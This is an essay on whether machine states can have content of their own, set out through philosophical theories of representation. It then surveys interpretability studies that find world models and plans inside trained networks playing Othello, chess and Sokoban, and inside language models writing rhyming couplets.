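We give a number inside DQN content when we call it an estimate of future reward, and we do the same when we call a pattern of activity in a classifier its "cat" state. A garden lamp is a simpler case. Its light sensor puts a 1 on a wire in daylight and a 0 in the dark, and the lamp comes on when the wire carries a 0. The person who installed it will say that 1 means "light". But if someone connected the wire to a rain gauge, the lamp would respond to the 1s and 0s in the same way, so it is hard to see how a 1 could mean "light" to the lamp. The wire's state would have content of its own only if it meant something without a designer, user or observer assigning the meaning.

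A state needs more than a reliable match with the light to represent it. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, borrows the example of the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree outside an Australian club. According to a sign, a wet rock means rain and a swinging rock means wind. Any other rock would do as well. Müller distinguishes the information a thing carries, which is whatever one can learn from its causal history, from what the thing is meant to represent. Information in this sense is always true. If a burglar shines a torch at the lamp's sensor at midnight, the 1 on the wire carries information about the torch, and it is mistaken only if it is meant to indicate daylight.

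A theory of content has to explain how a state can mean something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* divides this task into two questions: what makes a state represent anything at all, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another.

### Why codes are not enough

The philosopher Mark Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, starts from Morse code, in which three dots stand for the letter S. The dots are useful because a telegraph wire can carry them and cannot carry a letter. His argument then runs as follows:

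1. A code gets its content from what it stands for. Three dots mean S only because people who know the code already understand S.
2. The thing it stands for may itself be a code, as happens in computers, but this borrowing cannot go on for ever.
3. A code at the lowest level has nothing further down to borrow from.
4. It could then stand only for itself. It would represent whatever it represents, which gives it no content.
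5. So if all representations were codes, nothing would represent anything. There must be a more basic kind.

One reply is that the lowest level gets its content from the world, since the wire carries a 1 whenever there is light and nobody had to define that. Bickhard answers that the lamp receives only the wire's signal, and that only an observer sees both the wire and the light and uses the match between them to treat the wire as a code.

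A state also correlates with too many things for correlation alone to settle its content. In *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents*, Bickhard points out that a state that correlates with seeing a desk also correlates with activity in the retina, the light, the manufacture of the desk, and the fusion in the sun that fed the plants that became the oil the desk was made from. The state of the lamp's wire correlates with the light, the current in the sensor, the height of the sun and the time of day, and nothing in the lamp singles out one of these as what the state represents.

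Mistakes are a further problem for the view that a state represents whatever produces it. Suppose that cows produce a state, but horses also produce it on dark nights. On this view, the state represents cows or horses in the dark, so it is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that horses count as errors since they produce the state only because cows do, whereas cows would produce it even if horses did not. Bickhard replies with the example of a poison that fits a cell receptor because it resembles the molecule the receptor normally takes. The poison's effect depends on the normal molecule's effect, but not the reverse, yet the receptor does not represent anything.

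He thinks that training a network does not solve the problem. Training makes the network's states match certain kinds of input, but it does not give the network the information that there is a match, or what the match is with. Making the basic concepts innate, as Fodor suggested, does not solve the problem either, because evolution would then have had to produce them from something that was not yet a representation. Representations exist now but did not exist at the Big Bang, so there must be a way for them to arise.

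### Content that a machine can find false

Bickhard's *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* describes a machine that might have content of its own. One part interacts with the environment and ends up in state A or state B. When a certain goal is active, the machine carries out one strategy if that part is in state A and another if it is in state B.

A small robot on wheels could have the same light sensor as the lamp, plus a folding solar panel. While the battery is low, the robot unfolds the panel if the sensor reads 1 and drives on if it reads 0. When the battery is full, it stops. A reading of 1 therefore indicates that unfolding the panel here will charge the battery. Under a street lamp this is false, because the sensor reads 1 and the panel unfolds, but the battery stays low. The low battery is evidence of the error inside the robot itself, so no observer has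 to compare the reading with the world.

On this view, the content of the reading is what the robot can do there, not "light". There was light under the street lamp and the sensor worked perfectly, but the reading was wrong about what the robot could do there. Bickhard makes the same point in *Levels of Representationality* about a frog that flicks its tongue at a tossed pebble. The frog's state represents a chance to flick its tongue and eat. Flies explain why evolution kept the mechanism, but they are not part of the content.

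The theory would be circular if the goal or the expected result also had to be a representation. Bickhard therefore uses "goal" for a plain switch, like the one in a thermostat. The expected result must be a condition inside the machine, such as the battery's voltage, because an outside result would itself need to be represented. In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard explains how a programmer could build this with two pointers, neither of which represents anything on its own. One points to the routine to run, and the other points to a place in memory that will contain a 1 if the routine has the expected result.

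People think about objects and numbers as well as about what they can do next. Bickhard argues that, to an infant, a toy block is a web of possible actions. The infant can look at it, turn it over, chew it or throw it, and each of these leaves the others available, although burning the block would not. For numbers, he suggests a second system that interacts with the first and keeps track of things like how often the first has repeated an action. These are sketches, and they are far from explaining how someone can think about prime numbers.

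Bickhard also has to explain why a low battery counts as failure rather than just another event. He answers that a process has a function if it makes the system's own continuation more likely. A flame, for example, keeps itself hot enough to go on burning. A system that can switch between several ways of keeping itself going as circumstances change can continue in a wider range of conditions. Charging the battery has a function in this sense because it keeps the robot going, whereas a thermostat keeps the householder warm without sustaining itself. One could object that a working thermostat is less likely to be thrown away, but that depends on what the householder wants, and Bickhard is looking for functions that do not.

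### Does the feedback loop make the difference?

According to Bickhard, this minimal kind of representation can arise in animals and robots but not in "passive" systems such as networks that only process inputs. A classifier sorts inputs into kinds, as a sensor does, and in Bickhard's view the only difference is that the classifier was set up by training and the sensor by design. After an image classifier outputs "cat", nothing happens that could show it to be wrong. During training, the training program does check the output, by comparing it with a label that a person supplied.

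But a machine can detect its own mistake without acting on the world. Suppose a weather station has a barometer and a rain gauge. When the pressure falls, it stores a 1 as a forecast of rain, and a day later it checks whether the gauge has filled. If the gauge is dry, the forecast was false, and the station can register this just as the robot can register its flat battery, even though it has done nothing to the weather. Bickhard might count waiting as interaction, but then a machine's outputs need not change its later inputs. The station does need memory to hold its forecast until the gauge can test it. An image classifier fails because it doesn't store its outputs and check them later, and its lack of influence on the world seems less important.

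That creates a difficulty for reactive machines, because they have no memory. The solar robot, as described so far, is reactive. Under the street lamp it sits with its panel open for ever, and its state after a fruitless week is the same as after the first second. Bickhard's statements offer support both for and against this robot having content. In 1993 he counted the unsatisfied switch as information about failure, even if that information has no further effect. He thought it an advantage that representation could begin so trivially, because evolution could then produce it. But in *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* he contrasts indicating a result with simple triggering, which is all that a reactive machine does: a given input in a given state produces a given action.

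An engineer could give the robot a timer, so that it folds the panel and drives away after ten minutes without charge. It would then respond to its mistake, but it would no longer be reactive. Two more sensors would also do the job, one for the panel's position and one for the charging current:

| Light | Panel | Charging current | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | any | any | fold the panel and drive |
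| yes | folded | none | unfold the panel |
| yes | open | some | stay |
| yes | open | none | fold the panel and drive a few metres |

This robot is still reactive, but in the last row it responds to the failure of what it has just tried. The open panel records the attempt, much as the direction the maze robot faced recorded where it had been. A reactive machine in a feedback loop can therefore meet Bickhard's requirement if its body or surroundings hold that record. He could object that the last row is only another trigger, but his own indications are switches that make other switches possible, so the row seems to lack nothing he requires. The robot cannot learn, so it will make the same mistake at the next street lamp.

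Bickhard says that a thermostat *presupposes* certain things, for example that the room won't lose heat faster than the heater can supply it. These conditions for working well are facts about how the thermostat fits its surroundings, and nothing inside it represents them. If the window is open and the heater can't keep up, the thermostat leaves the heater on and has no separate response to failure.

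### Content from selection and learning

Teleosemantics answers both of the encyclopedia's questions by looking at history. A state represents a condition if it has the function of carrying information about that condition, and it has that function because selection or learning kept it for doing so. The best-known versions come from Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Nicholas Shea. Millikan's version stresses the consumer, her term for whatever uses the state. In a frog, for example, some brain activity guides the tongue. If that activity helped the frog's ancestors eat because it occurred when flies were present, it represents a fly today, and it misrepresents a pebble as a fly when a pebble sets it off.

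Bickhard and Millikan agree that the frog has made a mistake but disagree about what the mistake is. On Millikan's view, the frog would be mistaken even if it could never find out, say because it swallowed the pebble and felt full. Bickhard objects that a frog cannot inspect its evolutionary history, so only a well-informed observer could tell that it was wrong. A teleosemanticist can reply that a state can have content without the frog knowing what gives it that content, just as people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone could say what water was. If every state needed another state to specify its content, there would be an infinite regress, which Bickhard himself avoids only by saying that his indications work without being understood.

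His other objection is harder to answer. If a system's function comes from the history of earlier systems, the first system had no function, because it had no such history. The swampman would have working organs, but they would have no functions. Many teleosemanticists accept this, and Butlin accepts that the swampman would have no goals.

The theory does not require a machine to have a feedback loop. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, lists Butlin, Goldstein and Levinstein among those who apply this approach to AI. Supervised learning counts as the relevant kind of history. If training kept a state in a classifier because it carried information about cats, the state represents cats even when nobody is looking, and it is false when a photograph of a fox produces it. On this view, a purely reactive classifier can have content even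 though, if Butlin is right, it has no goal.

Even if a network's state has content, it may be difficult to say what that content is. Suppose that every cat in the training pictures is sitting on a carpet and that no other picture contains a carpet. A state that responds to carpets will match the label "cat" every time, so training will keep it. When it later responds to a carpet with no cat on it, it is wrong if it represents cats and right if it represents carpets. We could say it represents cats because the people who wrote the labels were looking at cats. But then its content seems borrowed from them, since the labels already had a meaning. Someone who thinks the content is the network's own might answer that these people are part of its environment, as flies are part of the frog's, and that the network no longer needs them after training.

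### Words about words

For systems trained only on text, the theory may give less content than people expect. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, analyses an algorithm that turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers. The project began with Word2Vec, published in 2013, one version of which learns by predicting which words will appear near a given word. Write v for the embedding of the given word and u for the list of numbers that stands for a possible neighbour. Then

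probability of the neighbour = exp(u · v) / the sum of exp(u · v) over all possible neighbours

where u · v means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If "grapefruit" is (2, 0), and the only possible neighbours are "juice" at (1, 0) and "parliament" at (0, 1), the products are 2 and 0. The probability of "juice" is then 7.4 / (7.4 + 1), or about 88%. If "government" is (0, 2), the same sum gives "parliament" 88%.

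Training keeps the numbers in a word's embedding because they predict neighbouring words. Mallory concludes that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear, so the embedding of "grapefruit" represents how the word is used and nothing about the fruit. He treats embeddings as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe something and direct a response at the same time. A bee's dance, for example, describes where the nectar is and sends other bees there. He also argues that a change from one embedding to another corresponds to a change in what they represent, as a move across a map corresponds to a move across the country.

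Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that adding pushmi-pullyu representations to the core claims of teleosemantics implies that every representation is pushmi-pullyu. That would make the label less informative about embeddings, though it would not change what the embeddings describe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, makes a broader objection. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution had selected for feeding and fleeing, and he thinks it loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. Mallory's result partly supports him. The theory still assigns content to the embeddings, but that content does not extend beyond the text.

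### Content from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes to define a system's functions without appeal to its history. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the deployment function. If the part's function is to carry information about something, it represents that thing.

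A part can have a function even if the engineers don't know it exists. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist cracking. No Roman could have known this. According to the abstract, forming plates was still the minerals' function, since this was how they contributed to what the builders wanted. In the same way, a unit in a neural network could have the function of detecting cats even if nobody had ever looked at it.

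The main argument for the proposal is that it suits the people who study networks. They want to predict and correct failures, so they care about the job a system does now, which may differ from the one training stabilised its parts for. The proposal also deals with the carpet problem. In an animal shelter that uses the classifier to find cats, the state represents cats and is wrong about a bare carpet. If a carpet-cleaning company uses another copy of the classifier to pick out carpets in customers' photographs, the same state represents carpets and is right.

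But two identical machines would then differ in content if their owners wanted different things. Unlike with a code book, nobody has to assign a meaning to the particular unit, but the content still depends on users. It is therefore not the machine's own in the sense used here, and Bickhard would call it a version of user semantics. The abstract is about which contents researchers should ascribe, and it does not claim that they are the machine's own.

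A machine's present structure may also fix the content of its states without users. *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that an artefact's compensating mechanisms can imply what would count as an error, even if no designer had it in mind. Suppose that the lamp's sensor gives higher readings when it is hot, and that a second circuit measures the heat and subtracts its effect. The correction makes sense only if the state is about light alone, not light and heat together. This narrows down the content of a state that already has some. It is less clear that it gives content to a state that had none, because a rock whose shape happened to cancel one effect of the wind would not seem to represent anything.

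### Robots that were supposed to do without

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that engineers could build intelligent machines without internal models. Müller describes the basic units of Brooks's robots as connecting sensors through logic gates to a fixed response. Adding timers turns these units into simple machines with a few states, and further layers can block the inputs or outputs of existing layers. In the robot Allen, the first layer avoids obstacles, the second wanders about and the third heads for distant places. No part of Allen holds a map or a plan. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, so the robot should look at it again instead of storing a description.

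Brooks wrote that the most one could say of his machines was that one process passes a number to another. *How Brook's Behavior-Based Robots Teach Us a Lesson About Knowledge* (2025) accepts this description and uses Herbert, a robot that roamed offices and picked up empty drink cans, to support the view that much intelligent behaviour needs no content. Herbert responds to certain features of its surroundings without recognising a can as a can. People do need content, the paper argues, because they interpret what they see. A patient with visual agnosia, for example, may see an apple clearly but not recognise it as one. Unlike Herbert, which someone has to reprogram, people can also change their own goals.

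Herbert's states may have content even though a designer can explain the robot without mentioning it. A complete account of a frog's nerve cells wouldn't show that the frog's states lack content either. Bickhard thinks that Brooks argued only against classical representation, in which a code matches something outside the system, and that robots like Brooks's lead naturally to interactive representation.

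Müller also finds Brooks inconsistent. Brooks says that each sonar echo in Allen "represented a repulsive force". Another of his robots, Toto, builds up a record of its wanderings, which by Brooks's own account gives it a map and a sense of where it is on the map. Müller concludes that the robots have as much or as little representation as traditional AI. He thinks Brooks really rejected central control, a single place where the machine assembles a model and decides what to do. Müller considers that rejection promising for intelligent machines, though not for conscious ones.

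In *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991), David Kirsh granted that a creature can do a great deal without concepts if its senses pick out the right features of its surroundings. But some tasks depend on things that no sensor can detect at the time. These include taking precautions, predicting what someone else will do, following advice and working out how much paper will wrap a parcel. Kirsh's reply gives reason to think that signals like Herbert's will not be enough for everything people do, but not that those signals lack content.

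### Knowledge without sentences

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked on robots in the same period and drew almost the opposite conclusion from similar circuits. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986), they showed how a designer could prove that a circuit has knowledge, although it stores no sentences and makes no inferences. Their definition, put simply, is

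a machine in state v knows p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state v

Suppose a robot has a sensor on each side that detects anything within half a metre. A gate outputs 1 when both sensors detect something. If doorways are the only narrow places in the building, the robot is in a doorway whenever the gate outputs 1, so in that state it knows that it is in a doorway. The designer did the reasoning in advance, like the engineer who filled in the maze robot's table.

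The definition is useful to an engineer who wants a guarantee, but it attributes knowledge too easily. If only rain can wet the Weather Rock, the wet rock counts as knowing that it is raining. The robot in the doorway also counts as knowing every theorem of arithmetic, because these are true in all situations. The robot can also never be mistaken, because if someone stacks boxes on both sides of a corridor and the gate outputs 1 there too, the definition implies that this state was never knowledge of a doorway. A representation should be able to be false, so this kind of knowledge is closer to what Müller calls information. It also depends on the designer's assumptions about which situations are possible, although the designer does not decide whether those assumptions are true.

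### Growing an ear

The accounts so far take a machine's sensors for granted. Peter Cariani, a theorist of adaptive systems, has argued since the late 1980s that this limits what any of them can achieve. A machine with fixed sensors gets its basic distinctions from whoever chose the sensors. It can learn to combine these distinctions in new ways, but it cannot make a new one. Two sensors that each read 0 or 1 give four possible inputs and 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort them into two groups. Training can only lead the machine to one of those 16. Adding a third sensor gives eight inputs and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them, some of which separate situations that used to look the same. Cariani concludes that a device must be able to build its own sensors to gain new meaning.

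His main example is a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the late 1950s. Pask put electrodes in a dish of acidic iron salt solution and passed currents between them. Metal threads grew where current flowed and dissolved in the acid if the current stopped. Nobody had designed any part of the dish as a microphone, but Pask supplied more current when the threads responded to sound. Cariani's *To Evolve an Ear* (1993) reports that after about half a day they had grown into a structure that could tell a tone of 50 cycles a second from one of 100.

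The ear shows that a device can acquire a distinction that its designer did not build in. Pask still decided that sound was what mattered, and his decision had the same role as a classifier's labels, so on a teleosemantic view the ear has content for the same reason a classifier does. Cariani's requirement seems to be about where new content comes from, not what it takes to have content. If someone froze the threads once they had grown, the ear would become an ordinary sensor with fixed responses, and it would distinguish the two tones as well as before.

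A camera makes the limit less severe in practice. A picture of only 100 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so a network that learns to sort such pictures will not run out of new groupings, though it will still never detect a gas leak that leaves no trace in the picture.

### The thermostat, the classifier and Herbert

In the table below, some entries extend an account to a machine that its author did not discuss.

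| Account | Thermostat | Trained image classifier | Herbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bickhard | presupposes things about the room without representing them | sorts pictures, no content | content about what it can do, if it can register a failed attempt |
| Teleosemantics | content only through its designer | content from its training | depends on whether its engineers' adjustments count as selection |
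| Deployment functions | room temperature, if people use it to control that | whatever its users need it to detect | drink cans, while people use it to collect them |
| Brooks | no model, and no need for one | outside his argument, which is about robots | numbers passing between processes |
| Rosenschein and Kaelbling | "knows" the room is cold if nothing else could put it in that state | rarely "knows" there is a cat, since other pictures can produce the same state | "knows" whatever its designers can prove |
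| Cariani | distinctions fixed by its maker | new combinations of fixed distinctions | distinctions fixed by its maker |

Only the first two accounts could give a reactive machine content of its own that might also be false, and they apply best to different machines. Bickhard's theory supports attributing content to Herbert more than to the classifier, because Herbert acts and can fail. Teleosemantics gives a stronger case for the classifier, because its states have a clear history of training, whereas Herbert's engineers set its responses by hand. The engineers adjusted those responses repeatedly and kept what worked, which could be called a form of selection. But they kept what worked because they understood the task, so Herbert's content may come from their understanding.

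A solar robot that learned from failed attempts how to tell the sun from street lamps would meet both theories' conditions for content. If engineers then switched off its learning, it would become a reactive machine that kept the table of responses it had acquired. Its states would still have content under teleosemantics, and also under Bickhard's theory, provided the robot could still register a failed attempt. The theories would still differ on whether that content was sunlight or a good place to unfold the panel.

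## What has been found inside trained networks that were given no model or planner?

In several neural networks, researchers have found forecasts, plans and representations of game boards that no designer put there. An engineer who wires a solar robot knows what each of its signals does, but nobody chooses a neural network's internal signals. Training adjusts the network's weights, which then turn each input into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers mean.

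### Reading activity and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. To look for the position in a board game, for example, they run the network on thousands of games, record its activations and the true contents of each square, and train the probe to predict the contents from the activations. They then test the probe on new games. They also train a probe on a copy of the network with random weights, because even that copy's activations carry some information about the input. If the first probe does much better, the network's training has made the position easier to read from the activations.

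A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. A probe could learn to predict the maze robot's whole route from the robot's position sensor, even though the robot only looks up its next move. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

Intervention is a stronger method, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts. If a pattern represents a white disc, replacing it with the pattern for a black disc should make the network respond as if the disc were black. Replacing a pattern that nothing later in the network depends on would make no difference. Any large change might disturb the output, though, so a good experiment compares the effect with that of a random change of similar size. The maze robot would fail such a test because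 it has no stored third move to alter.

### A board that the network never saw

In the board game Othello, each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and the colours determine which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules.

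The trained network's first choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened on the square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, which had a hidden layer, was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white.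 A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the pattern that a linear probe for "black" had to detect kept reversing. When a probe fails, the researchers may have tested for the wrong variable.

Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. In another 1,000 positions that cannot occur in play, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive, because the network could not have learned from any game which moves are legal on an impossible board.

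*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later work as showing that the network first updates its record of the board, then uses it to predict the legal moves. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), seven different language models trained on Othello learned very similar features of the board.

### A chess move two turns away

The Othello network keeps track of the current position. A network that plays chess well might also represent positions that have not arisen yet. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network receives one position and gives each legal move a probability, and on its own it reaches a rating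 of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins. They removed the ones a weaker network could solve and the ones Leela could not, which left 22,500. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then checkmates on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook's later move.

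To test this, they slightly altered each position so that the network preferred a different move, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original run. In a middle layer, copying the square of the later move (h4 in the example) cut the odds of the right first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the square they had altered and the destination of the first move, would on average lower 50% only to 37%.

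The network contains about 1.5 million numbers that control how much information passes from one square to another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just the number that links the later move's square to the first move's square to zero lowers the network's probability for the first move by enough to turn 50% into 18% or less. A probe could predict the later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

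The puzzles were chosen to favour look-ahead, so these results do not show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. They also concern a single line of play, and choosing between plans requires comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, but that this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles and argues that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move.

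### Plans that improve with time

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play from reward. Like the Q-learner in the two rooms, and unlike R-Max, the network had no explicit table of what follows from each action. Under the paper's definition, a system plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

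For each of the board's 64 squares, Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another probe predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

They then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares along it, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route:

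| Intervention in the network's last layer | Took the long route | Same test with random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Change where the player walks | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Change where the player pushes a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so the intervention's success rate has to be compared with theirs. In the first layer, the box intervention worked only 56% of the time, against 32% for random patterns.

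Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the plan that the probes read became steadily more accurate. During training, this extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the point when probes could read its plans well.

This is good evidence that plans exist in the network and guide its moves. The evidence that the network evaluates these plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples. In one, the arrows first follow a route that turns out to be blocked and then switch to a longer one.

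### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes chooses the rhyme before starting the second line, rather than improvising the line and looking for a rhyme at the end. They decomposed the model's activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

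When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Making the same kind of change anywhere else in the text had no effect on the last word. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. A poem about moonlight, for instance, ended with the path of "a lone white rabbit".

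But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They also say the method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are ones where it worked.

Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten model sizes. In all three families, a linear probe at the line break could identify the coming rhyme, and it was more accurate in larger models. But interventions showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Probes alone would have suggested that all three families plan their rhymes.

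*What's the plan?* does report that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by steering their earlier activity. Both findings may be right. If adding a strong pattern changes the last word, the model can use such a pattern, but it may not use the weaker one it produces itself.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a" before that word. In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

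### What a capable agent must contain

These experiments found models and plans in particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

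- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules do not change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent can see the whole state and does not choose at random.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal can have up to n sub-goals in order, such as "go to the kitchen, then to the charger", and can offer alternatives.
- For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

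The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a robot gets through a sticking door on 70% of its attempts, and we want to find this number from its choices alone. We tell it to make ten attempts, returning to the door each time, and to achieve either of two goals, getting through at most r times or more than r times. We set up the task so that its actions show which goal it has chosen.

The chance of getting through at most six times is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A perfect agent will therefore choose "more than r" while r is 6 or less and switch to "at most r" when r is 7. We can infer from the switch that the chance of getting through the door on each attempt is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and narrows the range to 0.694 to 0.704.

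A less competent agent may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For the sticking door, this gives:

| Longest goals the agent can handle (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

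An agent in the last row might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, yet we can learn as much from its choices as from those of a perfect agent with goals a tenth as long. For rare events, however, the error can exceed the probability itself. If the door opened once in 100 attempts, the error for a perfect agent with n = 101 could be 0.014, so the agent might not know that the door ever opens.

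With n = 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues prove separately that no method can recover even rough probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only outcomes of its very next action, so such an agent can be perfect without a world model. If it chooses "go" to reach room 2, we learn that "go" is at least as likely to lead there as "stay", but both probabilities could be high or both could be low.

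They also tested the method on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents whose sensors miss part of the state.

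Since 1970, cyberneticians have cited a similar result, the good regulator theorem, as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues think it shows much less, because the "model" could be a rule that gives the same output in every state. Their own theorem is a better reply to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. A robot can keep looking at the world, but it can't observe the results of actions it hasn't taken.

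The theorem shows that the agent contains a model in the sense that its choices determine one, but Richens and colleagues say this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A maze robot with a table of moves for every possible exit contains a map in this sense, because someone could reconstruct the map from the table, though the robot only looks up its moves. If the exit never moves, the robot has a single goal and the theorem does not apply to it.

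### Good predictions without the right model

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. The simulation used Newton's laws, by which the force on a planet depends on the masses and the distance. They then trained the network further on a small set of examples to output this force. If it had learned Newton's laws, it should have needed few examples. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong, and across many solar systems they fitted a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of data.

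The general version of their test examines how a network extrapolates. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues assign each board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the network on a few examples, and test its predictions on other games. They repeat this with many random assignments. A network that extrapolates from the board should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position, and often different answers for games that end in different positions. The Othello networks did this only weakly. They tended to group games by their legal next moves, even when the boards were different.

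Li and colleagues found the board in the network's activity and controlled its predictions by changing it, which showed that the network uses the board for the task it was trained on. The result from Vafa and colleagues does not necessarily contradict this, because they tested whether the network builds on the board when it learns a new task from a few examples, and found that it does not. The legal moves may be easier for the new training to use, since the network has to output them. Their test can therefore miss a model that is present. It is still a fair test of whether the model is useful for anything else, and networks that did better on it also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the board.

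"World model" also means different things in these studies. Richens and colleagues ask whether one can recover correct predictions of the next state. The planetary network comes close to that standard, although it has no actions to choose between. Vafa and colleagues ask whether the network's generalisations respect the structure that produced the data, as Newton's did and Kepler's ellipses did not, and the planetary network fails this test.

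### What the findings say about content and goals

Finding a pattern that a network uses does not settle what the pattern represents. According to teleosemantics, the Othello network's states represent the board if training kept them because they carried information about it. But since the network received only lists of moves, and each list completely determines the board, one could instead say, as Mallory does of word embeddings, that the states represent facts about the text. The impossible boards count against this reading, because no legal list of moves corresponds to them and the network still predicted the right moves.

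Bickhard requires that a system be able to register its own mistakes. The Sokoban player comes closest to meeting this requirement, because it carries its activity from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues give examples in which a wall appears during a level, the network's plan becomes wrong about where the player can go, and the network changes the plan. The chess network starts afresh with each position, so it cannot compare the position with an earlier prediction.

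| Network | What training rewarded or corrected | Input at each step | Memory between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
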